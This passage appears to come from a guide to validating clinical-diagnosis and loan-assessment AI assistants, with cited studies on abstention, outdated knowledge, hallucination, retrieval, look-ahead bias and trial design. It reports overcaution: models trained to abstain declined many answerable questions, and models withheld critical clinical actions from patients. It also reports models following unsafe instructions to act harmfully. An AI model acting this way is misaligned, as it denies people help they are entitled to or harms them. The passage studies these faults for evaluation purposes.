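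Some methods choose a threshold from test cases and provide a statistical guarantee on the error rate. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) points out that these guarantees assume the test cases and the live cases are alike. For example, if a threshold was chosen from last year's loans, its guarantee may not hold in a recession.

### When a model asks or defers too often

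A cautious model also does harm. A needless test costs money and may produce a false alarm that leads to more tests, while a deferred loan decision may leave a sound firm unable to pay wages. There is evidence that training for caution can go too far.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that developers had trained to abstain when retrieved documents did not contain the answer. In a version with 3 billion parameters, correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. A larger version attempted 42.7%, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. The original models had correctly answered 43% and 52% of the answerable questions that these two versions declined.

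Whether this is a fault depends on the intended use. *DeclineCraft* accepts answers from a model's general knowledge, while these models had learned to rely on the documents. Relying on the documents would suit the loan assistant, which must cite one for each figure, but it would be a nuisance if a diagnostic aid declined to interpret a common symptom because the patient's record did not explain it.

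Withholding information can also cause medical harm. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented models with matching clinical scenarios, framed as questions from a patient or consultations from a doctor, and found that they shared more with the doctor. Where ordinary safety caution conflicted with clinical need, responses to patients included critical actions 13.1 percentage points less often than responses to doctors. The models evidently had the information, since they gave it to doctors. A language model used as a judge found no harm from omission in 87% of the responses that a more structured evaluation had marked as harmful for what they left out. The clinic should therefore test the aid with the wording its clinicians use and have people check the answers for omissions.

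The deferral rule can account for delay by including it in the cost of a review. Suppose waiting for a reviewer causes an average of $100 of harm on top of the $20 in staff time. If an error still costs $1,000, the threshold falls from 98% to 88%, so the model defers less. The clinic can apply the same reasoning to tests, and count a request as needless if no plausible result would change the next step.

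In an emergency, the aid can propose action and ask for missing evidence at the same time. If a patient has crushing chest pain and low blood pressure, it can propose an immediate transfer and ask for an ECG while the ambulance is on its way. In a removal test, this response should get full marks, and an aid that waits for the ECG before proposing the transfer should lose marks.

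## Finding gaps and errors in domain knowledge

A model can give bad advice even with a complete file. It may never have learned a relevant fact, or may have learned an outdated version. It may also fail to apply what it knows, misread the file, or invent details that are not in it. These faults need different repairs, so an evaluator who finds a wrong answer should also identify the cause.

### Telling the four faults apart

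| Fault | Diagnostic aid | Loan assistant | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the fact | Does not recognize porphyria, a rare disease that can cause severe abdominal pain | Lacks one state's rule that both spouses must sign before a home can secure a loan | Ask for the fact directly, without a case, several times and in different words |
| Learned an old version | Gives a maximum dose that a new guideline has lowered | Gives last year's limit for a government loan guarantee | Ask questions that the old and new versions answer differently |
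| Has the fact but does not apply it | Can state the lower dose for patients with poor kidneys, but advises the full dose for one | Can explain a loan condition, but misses that the new loan would breach it | Ask for the rule in one conversation and give a case that depends on it in another |
| Misreads or invents what is in the file | Reports a normal ECG that is not in the record | Reads a minimum cash balance as a maximum | Trace each statement to a passage in the file |

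The tests work best in sequence. Suppose a bakery's existing loan has an unusual covenant (a condition the borrower has promised to keep) that bars it from borrowing more while its cash is below three months' wages. The bakery's cash is below that level, but the assistant's draft does not mention the restriction.

A reviewer asks the assistant to quote the covenant. If the quotation is missing or wrong, the assistant did not read the file correctly. If it is right, the reviewer opens a new conversation and asks what such a covenant would prevent. A wrong explanation points to a gap in knowledge, and a right one suggests that the assistant did not apply what it knew. The reviewer should repeat each step several times.

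### Whether reasoning training adds knowledge

A model that reasons better does not necessarily know more. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds to a model. Yue and colleagues find that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach in some attempts. Wen and colleagues reply that this finding depends on the measure, and that there are genuine gains when the measure takes the reasoning into account.

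Pronesti and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions. Its accuracy on MedQA rose from 59.8% to 64.4%, and its average over four sets of questions rose from 60.0% to 62.7%. A model from the same family with twice as many parameters, but without this training, averaged 61.8%, scoring higher than the trained model on two of the four sets and lower on the other two. We cannot tell from these scores how much of the gain came from learning new facts and how much from better use of facts the model already had.

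Gaps may persist after training because the training method, GRPO, can reinforce only answers that the model produces. If a model has a 1% chance of naming a rare disease in any one attempt, it has about an 8% chance of naming it at least once in eight attempts. If it never does, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't learn the answer. On a multiple-choice question with five options, however, a model that guesses has an 83% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts. Training can then teach the answer, but only for facts that the questions cover, so medical exam questions won't teach a model who must sign for a home loan.

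An evaluator can test for a gap in a model's knowledge by asking for the same fact 20 times. If the right answer never appears, the model probably lacks the fact. If it appears six times, the model recalls the fact unreliably, and clearer instructions may help.

### Guidance that has changed

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote test questions to distinguish whether a model lacks a fact or has an outdated version of it. They used language models to find 721 changes between versions of clinical guidelines and to turn each into a question. The options are the new advice, the old advice, two plausible but wrong answers and "I don't know".

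GPT-5 chose the new advice 70.7% of the time, the old advice 15.1% of the time, and a wrong answer that matched neither 2.9% of the time. Most of its mistakes therefore came from outdated knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 54.9%, 25.3% and 14.0%.

Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines and did not drop sharply at the training cutoff, which is the date of the newest text in a model's training data. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears in fewer training texts than long-established guidance. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a model's knowledge covers everything published before the vendor's stated cutoff.

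The models were also poor at recalling earlier guidelines. Their accuracy on those questions was between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. When bank staff review an old decision, such as whether a 2022 loan met the rules of the time, the assistant may apply today's rules instead.

### Guidance that the model does not fully apply

A model can also get the recommendation wrong even when given the new guidance. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. Their benchmark covers 1,709 revisions, 152 of which changed a dose or schedule.

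A second model, GPT-5, judged whether each response recognized the change, fully incorporated it, and was clinically correct. For example, a revision might lower a dose only for patients over 75 with poor kidney function. A response that gives the new dose but omits the kidney condition recognizes the change without fully incorporating it.

| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
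|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 14 models, but about one in twelve of its recommendations was clinically wrong even though it had the updated evidence. The medical model had no clear advantage over the general models.

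Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision, but only 61 of those were clinically incorrect, so an incomplete answer is not always dangerous. The clinicians accepted 52.0% of the 300 responses as complete, while GPT-5 accepted 57.3%. GPT-5 also helped build the benchmark, so some of its errors may affect both the questions and the marking.

Zeng and colleagues then instructed Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and the share of responses that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The rate of full incorporation hardly changed. A clinic can easily add such an instruction, but it should still test every condition attached to a new rule, with cases just inside and just outside each one, such as patients aged 74 and 76.

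### Invented and omitted details

The aid and the assistant both depend on reading files correctly. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, a team affiliated with Mount Sinai, evaluated Epic IP Insights at seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the design and results. Epic IP Insights is a generative tool inside the patient record, and it produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The team built an automated detector that split each summary into single factual statements and flagged invented ones.

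The team developed the detector on 30 summaries and checked it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary. On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the available notes. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning.

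The 11.79% figure is uncertain because the detector and the physicians disagreed on about 3% of statements. The true rate could be roughly 9% if those were all false alarms or 15% if they were all misses, and five summaries are too few to tell which. Most notes also went unused, which is not a fault in itself because records contain a lot of repetition, but the clinic needs to know whether any of those notes held something decisive, such as a drug allergy.

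Other studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things.

- Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in model-written notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect care.
- Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports on GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these, 42% contained something invented and 47% omitted relevant facts, although the errors had a low average potential for harm.

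A rate per summary can sound much worse than a rate per statement. If each statement has an independent 1% chance of being invented, a summary of 60 statements has a 45% chance of containing at least one invention. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's percentage is per statement or per summary, and should also ask about omissions, because tracing statements back to the file cannot reveal what the summary left out. An evaluator can test for omissions by listing the essential facts in a record beforehand and checking whether each appears in the summary. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians marked 75 of 208 summaries as negative, and their written comments included complaints of missing information as well as errors.

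Tracing can also fail when a model wrote part of the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment that added tentative, unsupported diagnoses to patient records in the style of AI-written notes. Language models repeated these diagnoses in later summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect the problem. The aid could then cite a real passage for a diagnosis that no clinician made. The notes were synthetic, and a clinician who reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses judged only 14 to be unsupported, so the experiment shows that such errors can spread but not how common they are. The clinic can reduce the risk by labelling AI-written passages and tracing important diagnoses back to an examination or test result.

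### Rare conditions and patient groups

An average score can hide gaps in knowledge of rare conditions. Suppose the clinic tests the aid on 1,000 cases, of which 20 involve rare diseases. The aid is right in 95% of the common cases and in five of the rare ones, for an overall accuracy of 93.6%. If it had missed all 20 rare cases, its accuracy would still be 93.1%. The clinic should collect extra rare cases and report the aid's accuracy on them separately.

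If models know less about new guidelines because few training texts cover them, the same scarcity should weaken their knowledge of rare diseases and local lending rules. Guan and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason to test models in both areas.

An evaluator can test whether a model treats patient groups differently by changing one personal detail and keeping the clinical facts the same. Respan (2026), a software vendor, summarizes a study that tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic descriptions. GPT-5 recommended unnecessary screening for several marginalized groups in every run, and less advanced testing for patients with low incomes. Missing medical knowledge cannot explain a difference between clinically identical cases, so the model must have applied its knowledge unevenly. The evidence is weak because it comes from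 a vendor's short summary, but other evaluators can easily copy the study's design.

The bank could change the owner's name or neighborhood without changing the accounts. If the risk rating changes, the bank may also have a fair-lending problem. To test whether language affects the aid's answers, the clinic could have a bilingual clinician translate a set of notes and check that the medical content is unchanged, then compare the answers for the two versions. The clinic can't test specialties this way, because a cardiac case can't be rewritten as an abdominal case with the same medical content. It can only report results for each specialty and compare them with specialists' results on the same cases.

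### Retrieval as a remedy

Many products use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned or correct one that is out of date, but it does not ensure that the model applies the fact or reads the patient's record correctly.

Guan and colleagues gave two models access to medical search tools and repeated their test. The scores below have a different baseline from the 70.7% above, so they can be compared only with one another.

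| Model | Search tool | Accuracy, current guidance | Accuracy, earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Retrieval always helped with earlier guidance, but for current guidance it helped in two cases and hurt in two. In one failure, the model answered wrongly even though the search had found the right guideline. Guan and colleagues attribute this error to conflicting material added by a web search, but it is impossible to tell from one example how often that happens.

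The bank's search could fail in similar ways, for example by returning the original loan agreement without the later amendment that tightened a covenant, or the accounts of a different firm with a similar name. A citation makes such a mistake harder to notice because the figure in the draft matches the cited document.

A simple calculation shows how the failures combine. Suppose the search finds the right guideline for 90% of questions, and the model then answers correctly 91.6% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the updated evidence. Suppose it is right half the time when the search fails. Overall accuracy is

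$$0.90 \times 0.916 + 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.874.$$

Perfect search would raise this only to 91.6%. Beyond that, the model would have to get better at applying what it reads.

An evaluator can find the weak stage in three runs over the same questions:

1. Run the search alone and count how often it returns the right document in the right version.
2. Give the model only the right document and score its answers.
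3. Add an outdated version and a related document, and score the answers again.

Errors in the second run are failures to apply the guidance, and a further drop in accuracy in the third run means conflicting documents mislead the model. If the drop is large, the clinic or bank can restrict searches to an approved library that excludes superseded versions. Someone then has to keep the library current, because the product will treat any old guideline left there as authoritative.

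### Look-ahead bias in tests on past years

Testing a model on past cases can also overstate how well it predicts, a problem usually called look-ahead bias. The bank might test its assistant on loans from 2019, because the bank now knows which borrowers repaid. But the model's training data may describe what happened to those firms, or to their industries, after 2019. The assistant would then appear to predict results that were, in effect, already in its training data.

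Most of the evidence comes from share trading, where results are public and known quickly. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) had models manage five large US technology stocks during six months of 2021, which their training data covered, and the second half of 2024, which it mostly did not. The table gives each strategy's return minus the return from holding the five stocks, in percentage points.

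| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, with a January 2020 cutoff | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners by a fixed rule | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three ordinary models lost most or all of their advantage in the later period. Benhenda sees this as a sign of look-ahead bias, which is plausible. But random trading, which can't draw on memorized data, also did 10.3 points worse, so some of the decline may reflect different market conditions. The test covered only two periods, and the models that held steady all came from one company.

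*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison with twelve small models whose yearly training cutoffs run from 2013 to 2024. On 61,000 news headlines about companies, models whose training data covered the outcome period gained an extra 0.264 percentage points of return per standard deviation. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

#### Hiding names and subtracting memory

Evaluators often replace company names with labels such as "Firm 1", but Benhenda cites work by Sarkar and Vafa showing that models can still recognize a company from context. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) explains that masking can also remove useful information. If the evaluator hides the numbers too, a large company that cuts 50 jobs looks the same as a small one that cuts half its staff.

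An evaluator can separate look-ahead bias from the effect of lost information by masking files from both before and after the model's training cutoff. Suppose masking lowers accuracy by 12 points on the older files and 5 points on the newer ones. The model cannot have memorized the newer outcomes, so the 5-point drop is probably due to lost information. If the two sets of files are otherwise alike, the 7-point difference between the drops is a rough estimate of look-ahead bias.

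Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, keep the names and try to subtract the memory. Their program scores each possible next word twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt that asks the model to recall what happened. It then combines the scores:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{memory}}$$

Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2.0 and "sell" at 1.5 using the data, but scores "buy" at 2.0 and "sell" at 0 from memory alone. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adjusted scores are 2.0 for "buy" and 2.25 for "sell", so the advice changes from "buy" to "sell". The program sets $\alpha$ higher when the model is unusually confident about a particular company and date.

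The largest effect across five models was a 67.1% cut in one model's average return for 2010 to 2020. Returns in 2025 changed little for the three larger models, as they should if the program removes only memory of the past. A bank may be unable to use this method with a vendor's model because it requires access to the scores for every word.

#### What this means for past loans

The bank's borrowers are mostly small private firms. Li and colleagues say that models recall little about obscure companies, so the assistant has probably not memorized whether a particular bakery repaid its loan. It may still have learned that restaurants did very badly in 2020, and masking the bakery's name would not remove that information.

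The bank can check whether knowledge of later events is affecting the test by giving the assistant only the industry, town and date of each past loan and asking whether the firm defaulted. If its answers predict defaults much better than the default rates known when the loans were made, such knowledge is probably affecting the test.

Loans made after the training cutoff are the safest test, but by the time their outcomes are known, the vendor may have replaced the model. Until then, the bank can use early signs of trouble on recent loans, such as missed payments. If the assistant uses retrieval, the bank must also block every document dated after the original loan decision. Otherwise, a search for a company that applied in 2019 could return the notice of its later bankruptcy.

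## Setting the validation standard

The tests described so far check for particular faults, such as ignoring a missing ECG or advising an outdated dose. The clinic and the bank must also decide how well a system has to perform before staff may use it, and what evidence would show that. They should write this validation standard before they see any results, because it is tempting to accept whatever score a promising product gets.

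The main kinds of evidence are listed here from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | Whether the model has the relevant knowledge | Whether its advice on a real case is complete and safe |
| Open answers scored by experts | Whether written advice contains harmful errors or omissions | Whether the scoring catches every serious error |
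| Past real cases | How the model does on ordinary, untidy records | Whether it works with live data, and what staff do with its advice |
| Silent running beside normal practice | Whether it works on today's cases, with the information available at the time | Whether its advice changes decisions |
| Randomized trial in use | Whether patients or loans do better when staff have the system | Rare harms, and how later versions perform |

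Even with evidence from lower in the table, the rest is still needed. For example, a trial may include very few heart attacks, while a collection of past cases can include hundreds.

### Examination questions and harmful choices

According to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), language models have saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge. A low score is still an easy reason to reject a product, but a high score no longer helps much in judging which product is safer.

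Published questions may also be in the training data. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It did so in 79.8% of the cases published before its training cutoff and 73.5% of those published later. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out some memorization.

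An average score can also hide dangerous errors, as it did in the simulated refill task, so the clinic needs a test that counts them separately.

A study led by Mount Sinai, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, used multiple-choice cases to measure harm directly. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the design. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models prepared clinical instructions, some of them unsafe, and had the models choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. In some runs, they added a brief reminder to verify any request that conflicted with safety or refer it to someone else.

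The models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time without the reminder and 10.1% with it. The rate fell for 19 of the 20 models. A model that has the right medical information can still fail this test, because the test measures whether it follows a bad instruction. The clinic could write similar cases in which a physician tells the aid to prepare a discharge before the second troponin result is back. The bank's cases might have an officer tell the assistant to leave a breached covenant out of the draft.

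The reminder's effect is another reason to test a product with its actual instructions, and to retest it if the vendor changes them. The models' choices also varied between runs. The researchers ran cases in groups of ten, and in about a fifth of the groups the model's responses did not all fall into the same category.

Even with reminders, one choice in ten was harmful, but the researchers wrote the cases to provoke unsafe choices, so this rate is not an estimate of the rate in hospitals. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

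### Open answers scored by experts

Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark scores a free-text plan for a patient instead of a choice from a list. The researchers drew its 100 basic cases from written questions that primary care physicians at Stanford sent to specialists, and altered them to protect the patients' identities. Physicians chose ten variations of each case that should not change the advice.

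For each case, the benchmark lists actions a physician might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or more should be in the plan, and leaving it out is a harm of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

Across 20 language models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

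Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for these cases, some with AI help and some without. The physicians did better with help, but they often left out good recommendations the AI had made, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. A clinic therefore cannot predict the quality of its clinicians' decisions from the AI's own score.

NOHARM probably overcounts omissions, because its automatic grader often counts an action as missing if the plan only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. Its cases are also mostly low-urgency outpatient puzzles, so a good result would be little evidence that a model handles chest pain well.

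#### Errors that a rubric does not catch

Many benchmarks score open answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scoring detects serious errors. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to medical questions, had another model insert one clinical error into each, and scored both versions. In one pair, the altered answer gave a hundred times the safe dose, but the two scores were indistinguishable.

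Their summary measure compares the scores within each pair:

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{share of pairs where the original scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{share of ties}$$

A rubric that always gave the original answer a higher score than the damaged one would score 1, and a rubric that did no better than chance would score 0.5. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, scored 0.599. For comparison, a rubric would score 0.6 if it gave the original the higher score in 30% of pairs, the damaged answer the higher score in 10%, and both the same score in the other 60%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, scored close to 0.5.

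Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although clinicians agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. They are hard to catch because people who write criteria in advance can't list every wrong number a model might produce. The errors inserted for the study may differ from those that models make on their own, so the study does not show how many real errors benchmarks miss.

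The clinic can use the same method to check the physicians who mark the aid's answers. If it plants 50 serious errors among those answers and the physicians find 40, they are catching about 80%. That figure affects how many cases the clinic needs to test.

### Past cases from an emergency department

Past cases show how a model handles records that nobody wrote for a test. The best-known comparison with physicians is another part of the work by Brodeur and colleagues, which *Science* published in April 2026. They took the records of randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital and cut off each record at three points. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who wrote them, and in more than 80% of cases said they could not tell whether a human wrote the list.

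The 2024 version of the paper covers 79 cases and reports these shares of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

In the published version, which has 76 patients, o1 scored 67% at triage and the two physicians scored 55% and 50%. The lead over the better physician is about nine patients. With a sample this size, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points.

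This is good evidence that a reasoning model can suggest diagnoses from a real written record about as well as experienced physicians, and perhaps better. It is much weaker evidence for the invented aid, because all the cases apparently ended in admission, and much of the aid's job is to separate such patients from those who go home. As the researchers note, emergency decisions are often more about where a patient should go and what to do immediately than about naming the disease.

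Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study did not examine whether errors were concentrated among older patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in about 25 of the 76 patients. A clinic repeating the study should first determine how many of the misses in its own test were dangerous.

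The physicians in the comparison worked from text alone. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the result validates the models' diagnostic performance on real data but does not mean that deploying them would improve care (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026).

### Silent running beside normal practice

In a silent trial, a fixed version of the system runs on live cases where staff will use it, but they do not see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, explains that they can reveal when data are unavailable or a prediction arrives too late to be useful. Past records often hide both problems. For example, a troponin result timed at 10:00 in the record may not have reached the clinician until 10:50.

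Silent trials also let a hospital test a tool locally. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a member of a team that reviewed silent trials warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. The team's review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 such trials in 16 countries. It notes that this stage has received less attention than developing models or testing them in formal clinical studies.

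The clinic could run the aid silently for three months. A physician outside the treating team would compare its advice with what the clinicians did and what later happened to the patient. The one exception to the silence should be when the aid proposes an urgent transfer and the clinician sends the patient home. Someone should review that case the same day, because a possible heart attack should not go unreviewed until the study ends.

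Silent running is particularly limited for testing a model that requests evidence. If the aid requests an ECG that nobody ordered, no result arrives, so the evaluator can judge whether the request was sensible but not the advice that would have followed.

Validation is easier for the bank. The assistant can draft an assessment of each live application while officers write their own, and a reviewer can compare the two before the bank decides. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this arrangement, which it calls shadow deployment, for high-risk uses where a full randomized trial is not feasible.

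### Randomized trials in use

Only a study of the system in use can show whether outcomes improve. The fullest evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters in the record and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

The early results were encouraging. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda reported that, across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

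In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

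| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the failure rate was higher with the tool. The two results probably differ because patients were unevenly split between the groups. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and only 24 in the other.

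The trial therefore showed no clear benefit, though a modest one cannot be ruled out. Agweyu and colleagues had optimistically planned for a tool that would halve the failure rate. Reviewers did rate the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. Fewer errors in the records may have made little difference to outcomes because many illnesses in primary care get better anyway, or 14 days may have been too short to see the difference.

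The abstract calls the assistance safe, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. As the discussion section states, the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, the group that matters most for the invented aid. The tool used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

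Validation that measures only agreement with guidelines can miss harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a separate safety study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, reports that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those encounters, although follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

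### Deciding what counts as the right answer

All these figures depend on a reference standard, which may be wrong. The usual remedies are expert panels, follow-up and adjusted samples.

#### Panels and follow-up

Experts disagree about which errors matter. When Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether an inserted error would change a patient's diagnosis or care, the pairs agreed on 81 of 117 answers (69.2%). Recorded decisions are no more reliable as a standard. In 61% of the NOHARM cases, the researchers had to adjust the original recommendations or add missing details before the specialists accepted the case. If the clinic simply scored the aid against what its own clinicians wrote last year, it would mark the aid down for improving on their decisions.

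In the Penda trial, two family physicians independently judged each possible treatment failure without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. They discussed any disagreements, and a third physician decided those they could not settle. The clinic can copy this procedure. It should also keep the original votes, because a case on which the panel disagreed is a poor reason to fail the aid.

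A panel makes judgements more consistent, but its members may all make the same mistake. For instance, the NOHARM raters worked mainly in academic medical centers and may expect more tests than a small clinic can provide.

Follow-up can correct a wrong diagnosis in the chart. If a clinician records reflux and the patient has a heart attack two days later at another hospital, the clinic will learn of it only through a telephone call or a shared record. The clinic could contact every patient in the validation sample after 30 days.

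Some patients will not respond to follow-up, and they may be the sickest. The Penda researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it. These are small shares of the total, but with only 196 treatment failures, the missing patients could have affected the comparison.

#### Loans that the bank declined

The bank cannot track repayment on a loan it never made. If it tests the assistant only on approved loans, it leaves out most of the applications that looked risky. One remedy is to give more weight to approved loans that resemble declined applications. Suppose the bank received 1,000 applications, with these results.

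| Firms | Applied | Approved | Defaulted | Applications that each approved loan represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ample cash | 800 | 700 | 14 | 1.14 |
| With little cash | 200 | 40 | 6 | 5 |

Among approved loans, the default rate is 20 out of 740, or 2.7%. With the weights, the estimate for all applicants is

$$\frac{14 \times 1.14 + 6 \times 5}{1{,}000} = 4.6\%.$$

The bank can use the same weights when it scores the assistant, so that errors about cash-poor firms count in proportion to how often such firms apply.

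The method assumes that the 40 approved firms with little cash were like the 160 declined ones. They probably weren't, because an officer had some reason to approve them, perhaps a visit to the premises that wasn't recorded in the file. If the 160 would have defaulted at a rate of 25% instead of 15%, the overall estimate would rise to 6.2%. The bank should report results under several assumed default rates for the declined firms. The method can't produce an estimate for a type of firm that the bank never approves, because there are no approved firms to weight.

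Other lenders' records may show whether a declined firm repaid a loan elsewhere, though on different terms. The bank could also approve a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise have narrowly declined. This gives the best evidence, but the bank must accept some extra losses.

Clinics have a similar problem. If nobody tested a patient's troponin, the record cannot show whether the patient had a small heart attack. A sample of only tested patients leaves out people whose symptoms seemed too mild to justify a test.

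### How many cases without a failure

Suppose the aid handles $n$ emergencies without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound, often called the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

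| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 written cases across ten kinds of emergency. Fifty cases is a reasonable number for comparing models, but a model that made no dangerous errors on them could still make one in about 6% of cases. Each kind of emergency had only five cases on average, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a model is safe for any one kind.

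The cases must also be of the relevant kind. Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients with chest or abdominal pain are having a heart attack. A sample of 3,000 such patients contains about 60 heart attacks. If the aid misses none, the clinic can say that the aid misses a heart attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 *patients*, but only that it misses fewer than 5% of *heart attacks*.

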